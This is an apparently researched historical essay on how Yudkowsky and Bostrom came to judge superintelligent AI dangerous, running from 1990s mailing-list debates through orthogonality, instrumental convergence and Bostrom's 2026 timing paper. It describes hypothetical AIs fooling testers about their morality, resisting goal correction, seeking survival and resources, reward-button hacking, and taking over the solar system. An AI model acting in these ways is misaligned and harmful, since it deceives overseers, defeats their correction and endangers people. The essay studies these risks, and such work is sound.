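Billy Brown, another list member, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying system. On 7 December, Brown (1998) asked why, in that case, anyone should build a seed AI at all. He proposed instead a powerful tool with a single goal. It would stop running once it achieved that goal, would lack full self-awareness, and could write other programs but not rewrite itself while running.

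Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He said he couldn't even try to slow nanotechnology down, since that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a company developing it. He argued that someone would eventually build a seed AI, so safety depended on who built it and when. He also doubted that Brown's tool would be safe. Anything clever enough to be useful would need much of the machinery that Brown wanted to leave out, and programmers might create self-awareness without realising it. The machine also might not follow the goals they wrote into it.

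Brown replied the same day that grey goo had never seemed plausible. Even a fairly specialised molecular assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so humans would develop it in small steps, and no group would get far ahead (Brown). This was a serious objection because the case for hurrying depended on nanotechnology arriving soon and all at once. Brown also distrusted any single being with unlimited power and preferred a Singularity created by many individuals who could restrain one another.

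A member called John Clark had argued that nobody could keep control of a mind vastly more intelligent than they were. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, replied that control was unnecessary if people chose the machine's values well, since "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." Brown (1998) told the philosophers to trust programmers on programming questions. Brown argued that people didn't know how to build a superhuman AI and could only make something that might evolve into one. A fixed moral module would eventually break in hundreds of thousands of lines of self-modifying code, and one that could change would mutate unpredictably. The machine might also object if it realised that people were trying to control its mind. Brown thought the best people could do was to teach it to work out its own rules and hope that these required it to be nice to other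 sentient beings.

Hanson suggested that they could do a little more by creating many AIs, watching how they treated one another in contained environments, repeatedly selecting the ones that behaved morally, and releasing them once their behaviour seemed stable. But Hanson (1998) expected evolutionary pressures to act on the AIs again after their release, so people could be confident of continued good behaviour only if the world rewarded it. Brown (1998) thought the test itself would fail, because even a mildly superhuman AI would work out what was going on "and fool us about its morality". Brown raised this problem in a few lines of an email, and researchers still worry about it. Such arguments did not alarm Hanson, and he was still disputing Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden intelligence explosion when they debated it in 2008.

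By 11 December the discussion had turned to narrower questions. Hanson doubted that AIs would have a unified system of goals, since many existing programs had conflicting goals, and Brown argued that a unified system would be the more sensible design. Bostrom explained that he was claiming only that almost all reasonable people call certain acts wrong, not that there were objective truths in ethics.

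By February 1999, neither of the main participants had changed his position. Bostrom wrote that month that people don't rationally change their most fundamental values, and that if AIs evolved to be indifferent to human welfare and annihilated humanity for its resources, humans would have "a right to expect more" (Bostrom). The same week, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with fixed initial goals, an idea he credited to Bostrom, would either keep a defective goal system or break loose when it redesigned itself (Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*).

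### What Yudkowsky already feared

In 1998 Yudkowsky already thought that AI could be horribly dangerous if people gave it the wrong kind of goals. In September he told a member who wanted an AI to follow its own rational self-interest that any such imposed rule "will drive the AI insane" (Yudkowsky). In December he wrote of "twisted, insane genies" and of a hell beyond anyone's imagination. So he held the weak claim, and he held something like the strong one about an AI built the way Bostrom recommended.

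He also favoured some precautions. In March 1999 he planned to teach an AI that it was fallible and that a human should review any change to its goals, because a small error could amplify itself. He wanted the AI to keep these precautions until it became a Power, when they would dissolve (Yudkowsky). He opposed any attempt to bind it after that.

Most of the later argument for danger was therefore on the list by the end of 1998, but different people held different parts of it. Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump in ability that would carry an AI rapidly past human level, as he explained in *Singularity Analysis* (1998). He also thought that superintelligences might use people's atoms for efficiency, and that values chosen by programmers would almost certainly go wrong. Bostrom claimed that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. Anyone who accepted all of this would have had strong reasons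 to expect disaster. Neither man drew that conclusion, because Bostrom thought people could choose the values well and Yudkowsky thought they didn't need to.

### How this bears on the charge

These statements came in the opposite order from the one the charge implies. Yudkowsky was campaigning to build a superintelligence when he encountered the argument that it might lack good motives, and he argued against that view. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to accept this premise, which he had known about and rejected for years. Bostrom also stated the premise before he made the strong claim. He was still looking forward to superintelligence in those messages, but they don't show how he first came to believe the premise.

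Critics have a stronger case on the importance claim. By his own account, Yudkowsky read a sentence and decided almost at once what to do with his life, and the long arguments about goals and meaning came afterwards. But he was recalling the moment about two years later, and the sentence was part of an argument by Vinge that he found convincing. In his 1999 *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky still described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors".

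They could also point out that he expected humanity's probable extinction before he expected AI to cause it. Perhaps the sense of doom came first and he later attached it to AI. The messages can't rule this out, and the religious pattern Thelot describes, with a time of trial before paradise, fits Yudkowsky's views in 1998 rather well. But a general expectation of doom wouldn't explain why he later came to fear the one technology he had been counting on for rescue.

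Yudkowsky himself noticed that his early optimism suited him. In "Breaker of Dreams" he called his first vision of the Singularity "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", since it had promised that he would survive and become a Power. Yudkowsky (2004) traced his mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences partly to annoyance with his parents and other people, who had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. That is a recollection, but an embarrassing one, and it describes a bias towards trusting machines. Bostrom openly wanted to survive and to upload. That wish explains the policy he favoured, but it would hardly have led him to doubt that superintelligence would be good, because if it wasn't, he might do neither.

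The clearest sign of conclusion-first reasoning in these messages is that Yudkowsky remained in as much of a hurry after he became less sure that AI would be friendly. In 1996 he was certain that the Powers would spare people, but by September 1998 he had lost that certainty. His hurry could reasonably be defended on the grounds that if the alternative is almost certain death, even a poor chance is worth taking, so the policy shouldn't depend much on the odds that AI will be friendly. But this defence depends almost entirely on the forecast about nanotechnology, which Brown had given him good reasons to doubt, and he was still relying on it three months later.

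Little evidence yet existed that could test anyone's predictions. In February 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been "flat wrong" to think an AI would keep a goal system well into superintelligence, though he still thought his old design would have worked. His forecast of nanotechnological war before 2015 was easier to check, and it proved wrong. He had become alarmed about AI more than a decade before 2015, so he did not adopt that concern to replace a failed forecast.

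## Yudkowsky's change of mind, 2000 to 2003

In January 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to build a superintelligence even at a 50 per cent risk of human extinction. By May 2004 he thought that anyone who built one without first solving a very hard technical problem would probably kill everybody. Documents written in between show part of this change as it happened. In 2008 he described the change in a series of essays, which sometimes conflict with those documents.

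### An institute to create the Singularity

"The Plan to Singularity" had proposed an institution to carry out the plan, and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with money from a supporter, Brian Atkins. In a note later added to the plan, he wrote that a private research team would now design the seed AI and that the institute did not currently intend to use open-source development.

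*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI designed to be benevolent towards humanity, so the phrase implies that designers had to supply the benevolence. But organisations file such forms after the year they cover, so this doesn't prove that "Friendly" was part of the purpose in July 2000. The Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the institute originally aimed to accelerate the development of AI, and dates its focus on risk to 2005. The two descriptions are compatible, since the institute could have tried to speed up AI development while also intending to make the AI Friendly.

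The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) announced this to the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, writing that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". A longer announcement on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, was titled *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It described the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as being to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. The institute was also starting to urge other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. This would have been pointless if every superintelligence became benevolent without help, so the institute's founders already allowed that an AI could turn out badly. The announcement does not indicate how likely they thought this was.

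### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's first long treatment of the problem came out in draft ten days later and in full that June. The surviving text is a later reissue in which at least the contact details were updated, but it still gives the speed of a computer chip as of March 2001.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) accepted much of what Bostrom had told him in December 1998. He argued that complicated traits such as selfishness took evolution millions of years to assemble and would not appear in a program by themselves, any more than pizzas would grow on palm trees. He used this argument mainly to reassure people. When asked whether AIs would serve their own goals instead of humanity's, he replied, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" But kindness is a complicated trait too, so by the same reasoning it would not appear by itself. He now proposed to build it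 in by transferring to the AI whatever makes a human altruist want to be altruistic.

Yudkowsky thought that a failed design could cause harm, and here he stated instrumental convergence, calling the means that different goals share "convergent" subgoals. He argued that a goal requiring constant attention is more likely to be met if a system with that goal survives and becomes more effective. If more computing power would help even slightly, and nothing in the system's goals gives any value to the way things are now, the system has a reason to turn all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. He allowed for exceptions. A system whose goal can be achieved once and never undone has no reason to survive afterwards, and a system whose goal is to end its own existence won't try to survive at all.

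Yudkowsky wrote that these subgoals were "not a killer problem" for Friendly AI, because an AI that wanted to help people would not choose a means that killed them. Yet on the next page he wrote that the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was Friendly was the drive to convert everything into computers.

By June 2001, Yudkowsky firmly held the weak claim. He called AI an existential risk, said that the future of humanity was at stake, and noted that Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. He gave no overall probability of failure, but he was optimistic. He hoped to win "cleanly, safely" and without coming near the limits of the first set of safety margins. He expected making an AI Friendly to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project. He also thought building an AI at all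 on the computers of 2001 would take more genius than making it Friendly.

Much of this optimism came from the design. Yudkowsky did not want to give an AI a fixed definition of good behaviour, an approach he had attacked in 1998 when Bostrom suggested something like it. He wanted the AI to treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what Friendliness was, so that it could discover and correct their mistakes. If this worked, the programmers would need to get only the basic structure right. He thought it conceivable that even a "nearly skeletal" version could fill in what was missing on the way to superintelligence.

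His main worry was that people would eventually be able to build an AI without being clever enough to make it safe, because growing computing power would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to make one Friendly. This is most of the case for the strong claim, but in 2001 he presented it as a reason to move quickly. He argued against regulating AI or giving it up, and recommended creating Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough. He thought success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence", provided that power corrupts only humans.

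### The strong claim in 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI's goal should be to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act where those wishes agreed. But Yudkowsky began by warning that the hard part was designing a framework for the AI's goals "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species", not choosing a goal.

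He gave two examples. Programmers might build an AI that values a reward button, which users press when the AI pleases them, and it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. Or they might train an AI to make people smile, and it might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In both cases the AI pursues what the programmers specified, which only resembles what they wanted.

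Yudkowsky contrasted Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He thought someone could do that just by trying techniques until a few worked together well enough for the AI to improve itself, without necessarily understanding why. More computing power would make this easier but would not help with Friendly AI at all. He wrote of careless builders, "Mostly, they're just gonna kill ya." He thought any one of them was unlikely to build a superintelligence, but there were plenty of them and the task was getting easier every year. This amounts to the strong claim, although he gave no number and said that someone who rose to the challenge could do better.

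Yudkowsky was even blunter that December, when another member of SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, wanted to tell investors what AI was likely to do. He answered, "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He added that getting it to do something useful for people would take "a little more work". He now said that Friendly AI was harder than AI, the reverse of his view in 2001. He also said he yearned for the days when he thought he could just throw promising algorithms at the problem.

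Yudkowsky therefore moved from the weak claim to the strong one sometime between June 2001 and May 2004. The two long papers don't show exactly when or why he did so, and the main evidence for both is his own account.

### How Yudkowsky explained it in 2008

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced his first doubt to 2000. He still believed he had proved that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all. Then he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could dismiss this on his own premises, because if nothing was right, respecting people's preferences wasn't right either. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project and support a different one, and he had prided himself on a theory that gave nobody a reason to fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Atkins, who was funding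 the institute and would probably prefer not to die. So he began to design what he considered a minor fix, a backup morality in case superintelligences did not discover the true one.

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* covers 2001. By then Yudkowsky regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent, without giving up his project. He had stopped assuming that AI could not be dangerous, and later wrote that this should have made him rethink everything built on that assumption. Instead he gave up the open-source plan, repeated his old arguments against restricting technology, and still intended to start programming once the institute had enough money. Because his opinion changed in small steps, he had time after each one to repair the case for the same strategy. In 2002 he still wasn't sure that his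 original plan would have failed.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the decisive moment came when Yudkowsky understood the general idea of an optimization process. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, since natural selection is blind and people plan ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design stuck too closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to build.

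Yudkowsky then tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that worked backwards in time to ensure that a certain event, C, happened. C required an earlier event, B, which in turn required a still earlier event, A. An observer would see a series of events that seemed designed to bring about C, though no mind had designed them.

Natural selection, a human planner and the imaginary effect all "squeeze" the future into a small part of the range of things that could have happened. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process need not understand anything, want anything or resemble a person.

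This mattered because, if someone describes a machine as having a goal, it seems natural to ask whether it might be wise enough to see that another goal is better, or might realise that its programmers meant something else. Nobody would ask this about a physical effect that makes C happen. Yudkowsky came to see an artificial mind in the same way, as a physical process. It takes in information through its senses and uses a model to predict what would follow from each action it could take. A utility function ranks those predictions by assigning a number to each possible outcome, and the machine acts on the best one. In the standard notation of decision theory, it picks the action *a* for which the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o* is greatest, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the number assigned to *o*.

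Greater intelligence improves a machine's predictions and its search for good actions, but it doesn't change the utility function U. Suppose U counts only working computers, and the machine can either leave the Earth alone and end up with 1,000 of them or take the Earth apart and end up with 1,001. It will take the Earth apart. A more intelligent machine would do so more efficiently, and might understand that people object, but U doesn't count their objections. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky reached by asking how a mind works physically, whereas Bostrom had pointed to clever people who are wicked.

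Yudkowsky then reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that it would have "pointlessly" wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain why. Presumably a machine built to look for the meaning of life would first gather whatever might help with any goal, and would never stop if it never found an answer. In 1998 he had been prepared to accept human extinction if it led to something greater. A solar system full of idle computers would not be something greater, so he lost that consolation as well as his optimism.

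Readers noticed some of the argument's limits at once. In the comments under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this kind, and that he knew of no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. His example was a program that forever switches the world back and forth between two states. No ranking of the two states explains this, because a program that preferred one would keep the world in it. Another reader suggested assigning the highest utility to the whole alternating history. Roko answered that anything would then count as maximizing some utility function, so saying that a mind does so would no longer help predict what it will do. Yudkowsky agreed that not all minds are good optimizers and that human minds are "hacks", but stood by the insight.

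Given Roko's objection, the argument shows only that a superintelligence with disastrous goals is possible, which supports the weak claim. To reach the strong claim, Yudkowsky also needed to believe that people would probably build an optimizer, and that nearly all the utility functions they could specify would leave out something vital. The 2004 arguments about smiley faces and reward buttons support the second belief, and they do not follow from the story about the backwards effect.

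### How far to trust the account

Yudkowsky warned readers that he wasn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. A commenter then corrected him again, recalling that the change "mostly happened about a year earlier" and that *Creating Friendly AI* had come as an intense relief. The commenter's date for its release, late 2000 or early 2001, is also slightly too early, since the draft appeared in April 2001.

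Records from the time mostly support the commenter. Yudkowsky recalled being unsure in 2001 whether a superintelligence could really turn everything into paperclips. But *Creating Friendly AI* had discussed an AI that destroys humanity because it needs the solar system for computing power to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. He attributed the example to sceptics, but he also explained in his own words why an AI might do this. He had therefore described the danger about a year before the insight that supposedly revealed it to him. He also called AI an existential risk, which suggests that he didn't see the danger as merely an unlikely contingency.

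The two can be reconciled, since he may have understood the danger as one way a Friendly AI could fail, and only later seen that his own early design would certainly have ended that way. He wrote in 2008 that he had "never quite admitted" this to himself, which a published paper would not show. Even so, the change was probably more gradual than his account of a single awakening suggests. He was telling the story to teach readers to admit a large mistake all at once, and a sudden break makes that lesson more vivid.

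Other details of his account have better support. The note on "The Plan to Singularity" confirms that he dropped the open-source approach, and *Creating Friendly AI* contains the arguments against giving up technology that he remembered repeating. The date of his first doubt also has some support. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, four years before the essays, Yudkowsky wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty, which would have been in 1999 or 2000. But in 2004 he said the problem had been too uncomfortable to face, whereas in 2008 he said it had first looked like a minor flaw. Both versions are unflattering, which makes it less likely that he invented them, and neither includes an early fear of AI that he later found reasons for.

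### What changed and what stayed the same

One way to read this history is that an argument overturned a conclusion Yudkowsky was committed to. He had publicly defended the benevolence of superintelligence since 1996 and had founded an institute to build one. In the documents, he states instrumental convergence in 2001, while he still expected to succeed comfortably, and makes the strong claim only later. This is the order we would expect if he reasoned from premises to a conclusion. His new conclusion was also unwelcome, because it meant that the methods he had planned to use were likely to kill everyone. By December 2004 he would accept only algorithms whose workings he understood, within a complete theory that did not yet exist.

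Yudkowsky's account of his first doubt supports the same conclusion. He was trying to perfect a hopeful theory so that nobody could object to it, not looking for reasons to be afraid. Specifying a morality in detail showed him how much the theory had taken for granted. Bostrom had already given him the central premise in 1998 without persuading him, which suggests that the work he did in between changed his mind. But he may instead have listened only once he had a fallback plan that let him keep his project.

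Plenty of evidence also supports another reading, in which his mission and the importance claim stayed fixed while the expected outcome changed from good to bad. In April 2004 a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), quoted the institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", almost the same aim as three years earlier. The wording may have been old by then, but in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* Yudkowsky still hoped to find the money and the people to launch a superintelligence before anyone else did. He also expected throughout that an AI would improve itself very quickly once it could improve itself at all. A reader of the sequel to his essays, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, asked him how far back he had gone in reconsidering his decisions. In these documents he reconsidered how to build a superintelligence and what it would do,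 but not whether it was what mattered most.

His reason for hurrying also changed. In 2001 it was still partly that AI should arrive before nanotechnology, but in 2004 he wanted to beat other AI projects. Such a shift is a sign of conclusion-first reasoning, and Yudkowsky more or less admitted this when he described finding new justifications for the same plan. But he had already argued in December 1998 that someone would eventually build a seed AI and that safety depended on who did it, so he did not invent the later reason when the earlier one weakened. And if he was right that nobody could prevent superintelligence, trying to build a safe one first made sense whether he was hopeful or afraid. That he kept the same mission is therefore only weak evidence that he was protecting it.

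The two readings concern different beliefs, and both are largely correct. The evidence that Yudkowsky reasoned from a fixed conclusion is quite good for the importance claim and for his plan to build a superintelligence himself. It is poor for the strong claim, because until at least 2001 he was protecting the conclusion that his plan would turn out well. His new fear did give the institute a larger purpose, since it could now claim to be saving humanity from other people's AIs as well as from nanotechnology. But the institute had enough purpose and funding for its work before he became afraid, and nothing in these records suggests that he adopted the fear to get more of either.

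## Bostrom's published work on superintelligence, 1997 to 2026

When Bostrom debated Yudkowsky in December 1998, he had been writing about the danger from superintelligence for at least a year, though only in passing. Over the next sixteen years he expanded those few sentences into a book. His papers have fairly firm dates, so they show how much he claimed at each stage and the reasons he gave.

### From a forecast to a warning

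Bostrom (1997) argued in a draft dated 10 December that superintelligence could arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He estimated that simulating a human brain would take between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, the best ones would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

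Near the end Bostrom asked whether people would choose to build such machines. He expected some political opposition because of "the dangers to the continued existence of the human species" that they might pose. He said it was contentious whether people could contain this danger, and guessed that they would build the machines even without a guarantee that the machines would obey. This is the weak claim, and he gave no argument for it. In the published version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which he revised in October 1998, he asked instead whether programmers could give the machines motives that would guarantee they did no harm. He took no position on that either, but he had begun to treat the danger as a problem about motives shortly before he raised it with Yudkowsky.

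*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed existential risks of every kind. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence as a less likely cause of sudden extinction than the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, or the shutdown of a computer simulation that humanity might be living in. Yudkowsky had cited this ranking from a 2001 version of the paper. Bostrom gave superintelligence one paragraph, in which programmers mistakenly turn a means into an end, with much the same result as in Yudkowsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but gave no separate figure for AI.

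In the same paper Bostrom considered whether fiction distorts such judgements, as critics of AI-risk advocates now allege. He thought people overrate dangers that make good stories, such as an army of robots that heroes repel, and underrate sudden extinction with no survivors. Correcting for this bias might raise the estimated risk of extinction. A critic could fairly reply that this correction favoured Bostrom's own subject.

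In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that it seemed "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a superintelligence, he wrote, might turn first the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. He did not explain why intelligence would fail to correct the goal.

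Bostrom argued for only one premise, that a superintelligence would keep its goals. A machine with a clear top goal would judge any change to that goal by the goal it already has, and would usually reject the change. In the same way, a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you, because your friend cares about you now and can see what the change would lead to. Bostrom presented this mainly as a reassurance, since an AI that started out friendly could be relied on to stay friendly.

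Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, because otherwise people would have to survive both. If each carried a 20 per cent chance of extinction, the total risk would be 20 per cent if superintelligence came first and 36 per cent if it came second. The advantage shrinks if nanotechnology is less dangerous, and it can disappear if waiting would make superintelligence safer.

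### What the 2012 paper added

Nine years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and argued for it. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone can search for the best plan for any goal, so being good at such searches does not determine which goal to pursue.

The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them, a claim Yudkowsky had relied on in 1996. Bostrom noted that this fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. So that the thesis would not depend on Hume, he added that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that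 it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may be irrational, but the man could still plan superbly. Bostrom could therefore grant that a fully rational agent would have to be moral, because a machine could be dangerously capable without being fully rational in that sense.

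This argument establishes only which minds are possible, as Bostrom acknowledged. He added that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to program than human values. He gave little support for that claim, although the case that disaster is likely and not just possible depends heavily on it.

He also defended instrumental convergence, crediting the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had published two papers on the idea in 2008. Bostrom described five means that would help with a wide range of goals:

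- **Survival:** an agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal.
- **Stable goals:** its present goal is more likely to be met if it still has that goal in future.
- **Greater intelligence:** better reasoning usually leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** it can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **More resources:** matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

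Even a modest goal might lead a machine to seek unlimited resources. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so checking again slightly raises its chance of success. If it can check without giving up anything it values, and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

In 2003 Bostrom illustrated this danger with one example, the paperclip maker. By 2012 he had a general reason to expect it from machines with many goals, as well as a list of exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust its promises. One with access to good advice might not need more intelligence. Competition with equally powerful agents might make expansion pointless. He concluded that people could not "blithely assume" that a machine calculating pi would leave them alone.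 Even a cooperative machine, he wrote, would turn on them if it expected to do better by destroying them, though he did not say that this was likely.

### Catastrophe as the default outcome

The 2012 paper became a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), with the same title and the same five headings. In the next chapter, Bostrom asked whether the default outcome is doom. According to the philosopher John Danaher's blog series, *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's answer rests on three theses: orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the claim that the first superintelligence could gain such a lead that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. If it did, and its goals left out human welfare, it would have reason to gather resources, including everything people need.

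Bostrom also argued that good intentions might not prevent this. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher explains Bostrom's idea of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves a harmless-sounding goal in a way its programmers would hate. Yudkowsky's machine that covers the solar system with smiley faces would be an example.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) formally reconstructs the book's reasoning and gives its central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion. This is the closest Bostrom had come to the strong claim. "Default" corresponds to "unless something changes", but "plausible" is weaker than "probable". Readers often missed the difference. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Futures*, took Bostrom to argue that the default outcome was likely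 to be catastrophic. The conclusion also depends on one machine getting far ahead of all others, an assumption that critics later attacked.

### An early worry with a late defence

Bostrom therefore mentioned the danger more than fourteen years before he published a full defence of its main premises. This gives critics very little evidence that he settled on the conclusion first and found arguments for it later, because an early worry and a late defence are about equally likely either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). People often suspect that something is true before they can show it. Mathematicians conjecture theorems years before anyone proves them, and we don't conclude from the delay that the proof is a rationalisation.

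Other evidence could show whether Bostrom was defending a fixed conclusion or developing a theory. If he was defending a conclusion, we would expect him to be about as confident at the start as at the end, and to leave out considerations that didn't support it. If he was developing a theory, he would probably have changed the claim as he worked and reported exceptions along the way, and the early versions would contain the main reason in outline. Private drafts would be especially useful, above all any in which he tried to refute his own argument or gave up one that had failed.

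Bostrom's published work fits the second description better. He mentioned the danger without supporting it in 1997, placed it fourth on a list in 2002, and called catastrophe a plausible default only after arguing for the premises. His posts of December 1998 already contained the main reason for concern, that intelligence does not guarantee good motives. The best evidence is how he used the argument about stable goals in 2003. He used it chiefly to explain why a friendly AI would stay friendly, although it equally implies that a badly designed one would resist correction. Someone looking for reasons for alarm would be unlikely to introduce the argument as reassurance.

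The exceptions in the 2012 paper are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them apply to agents with rivals or limited powers, and the machine Bostrom feared might have neither. He also never withdraws an argument for danger in these papers, so they don't show whether he would have worried less if one had failed.

A critic could instead suggest that Bostrom was interested in extinction first and settled on AI later. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile by Khatchadourian (2015), gives this some support. Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to estimate how long humanity will last. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risks. The other dangers came to seem less compelling to him while the AI chapter kept growing, until he moved it into a new file. But Bostrom could study extinction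 without thinking it likely. In 2002 he wrote that even a 1 per cent risk would deserve very serious attention, because so much was at stake. He also didn't need AI to have a catastrophe to write about, because he already had nanotechnology, which he had ranked first.

### Whether he wanted to believe it

Bostrom had strong reasons to hope that superintelligence would turn out well. In 1997 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which shared the Extropians' hope of overcoming human limits but was more academic. He described his background to Khatchadourian as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". He also pays Alcor to freeze his body when he dies, in case future technology can revive him. In 2003 he listed reviving frozen patients among the things a superintelligence would probably make possible, along with ending disease and poverty.

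He kept these hopes after he became known for his warnings. At the Royal Society in 2015, he told AI researchers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. Some fellow enthusiasts thought his caution was out of place. Steve Fuller, a sociologist writing for the IEET, called his concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

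Catastrophe was therefore an unwelcome conclusion when Bostrom first wrote about it. He had less to lose by it later. From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied such dangers, and by his own reasoning even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could matter more than almost anything else a person might do. Together these gave him a professional interest in the danger, but he published the 2002 and 2003 papers before the institute existed.

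### The case for haste in 2026

The institute closed in April 2024 (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Less than two years later, Bostrom published a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which supports building superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk. It compares this to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive is going to die of something. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom as saying that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, but that phrase greatly understates the risk that is acceptable in Bostrom's simplest model.

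In that model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

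Bostrom then adds the option of waiting, which gives researchers time to make the machine safer while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level every year, the best delay under his formula is about nine years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, so he suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

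These results depend on counting only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, at least from an "impersonal and secular perspective", which also counts people who might live in future. Extinction is a far greater loss on that view, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that even very long delays could then be justified if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse this view too, but had set the analysis aside and might never do it. In the discussion there, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom added that he would not call the narrower view correct or endorse it all things considered.

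This did not satisfy Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says Bostrom greatly influenced him. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's disclaimers make that reading too simple, but readers looking for advice will find a more detailed case for haste than for delay.

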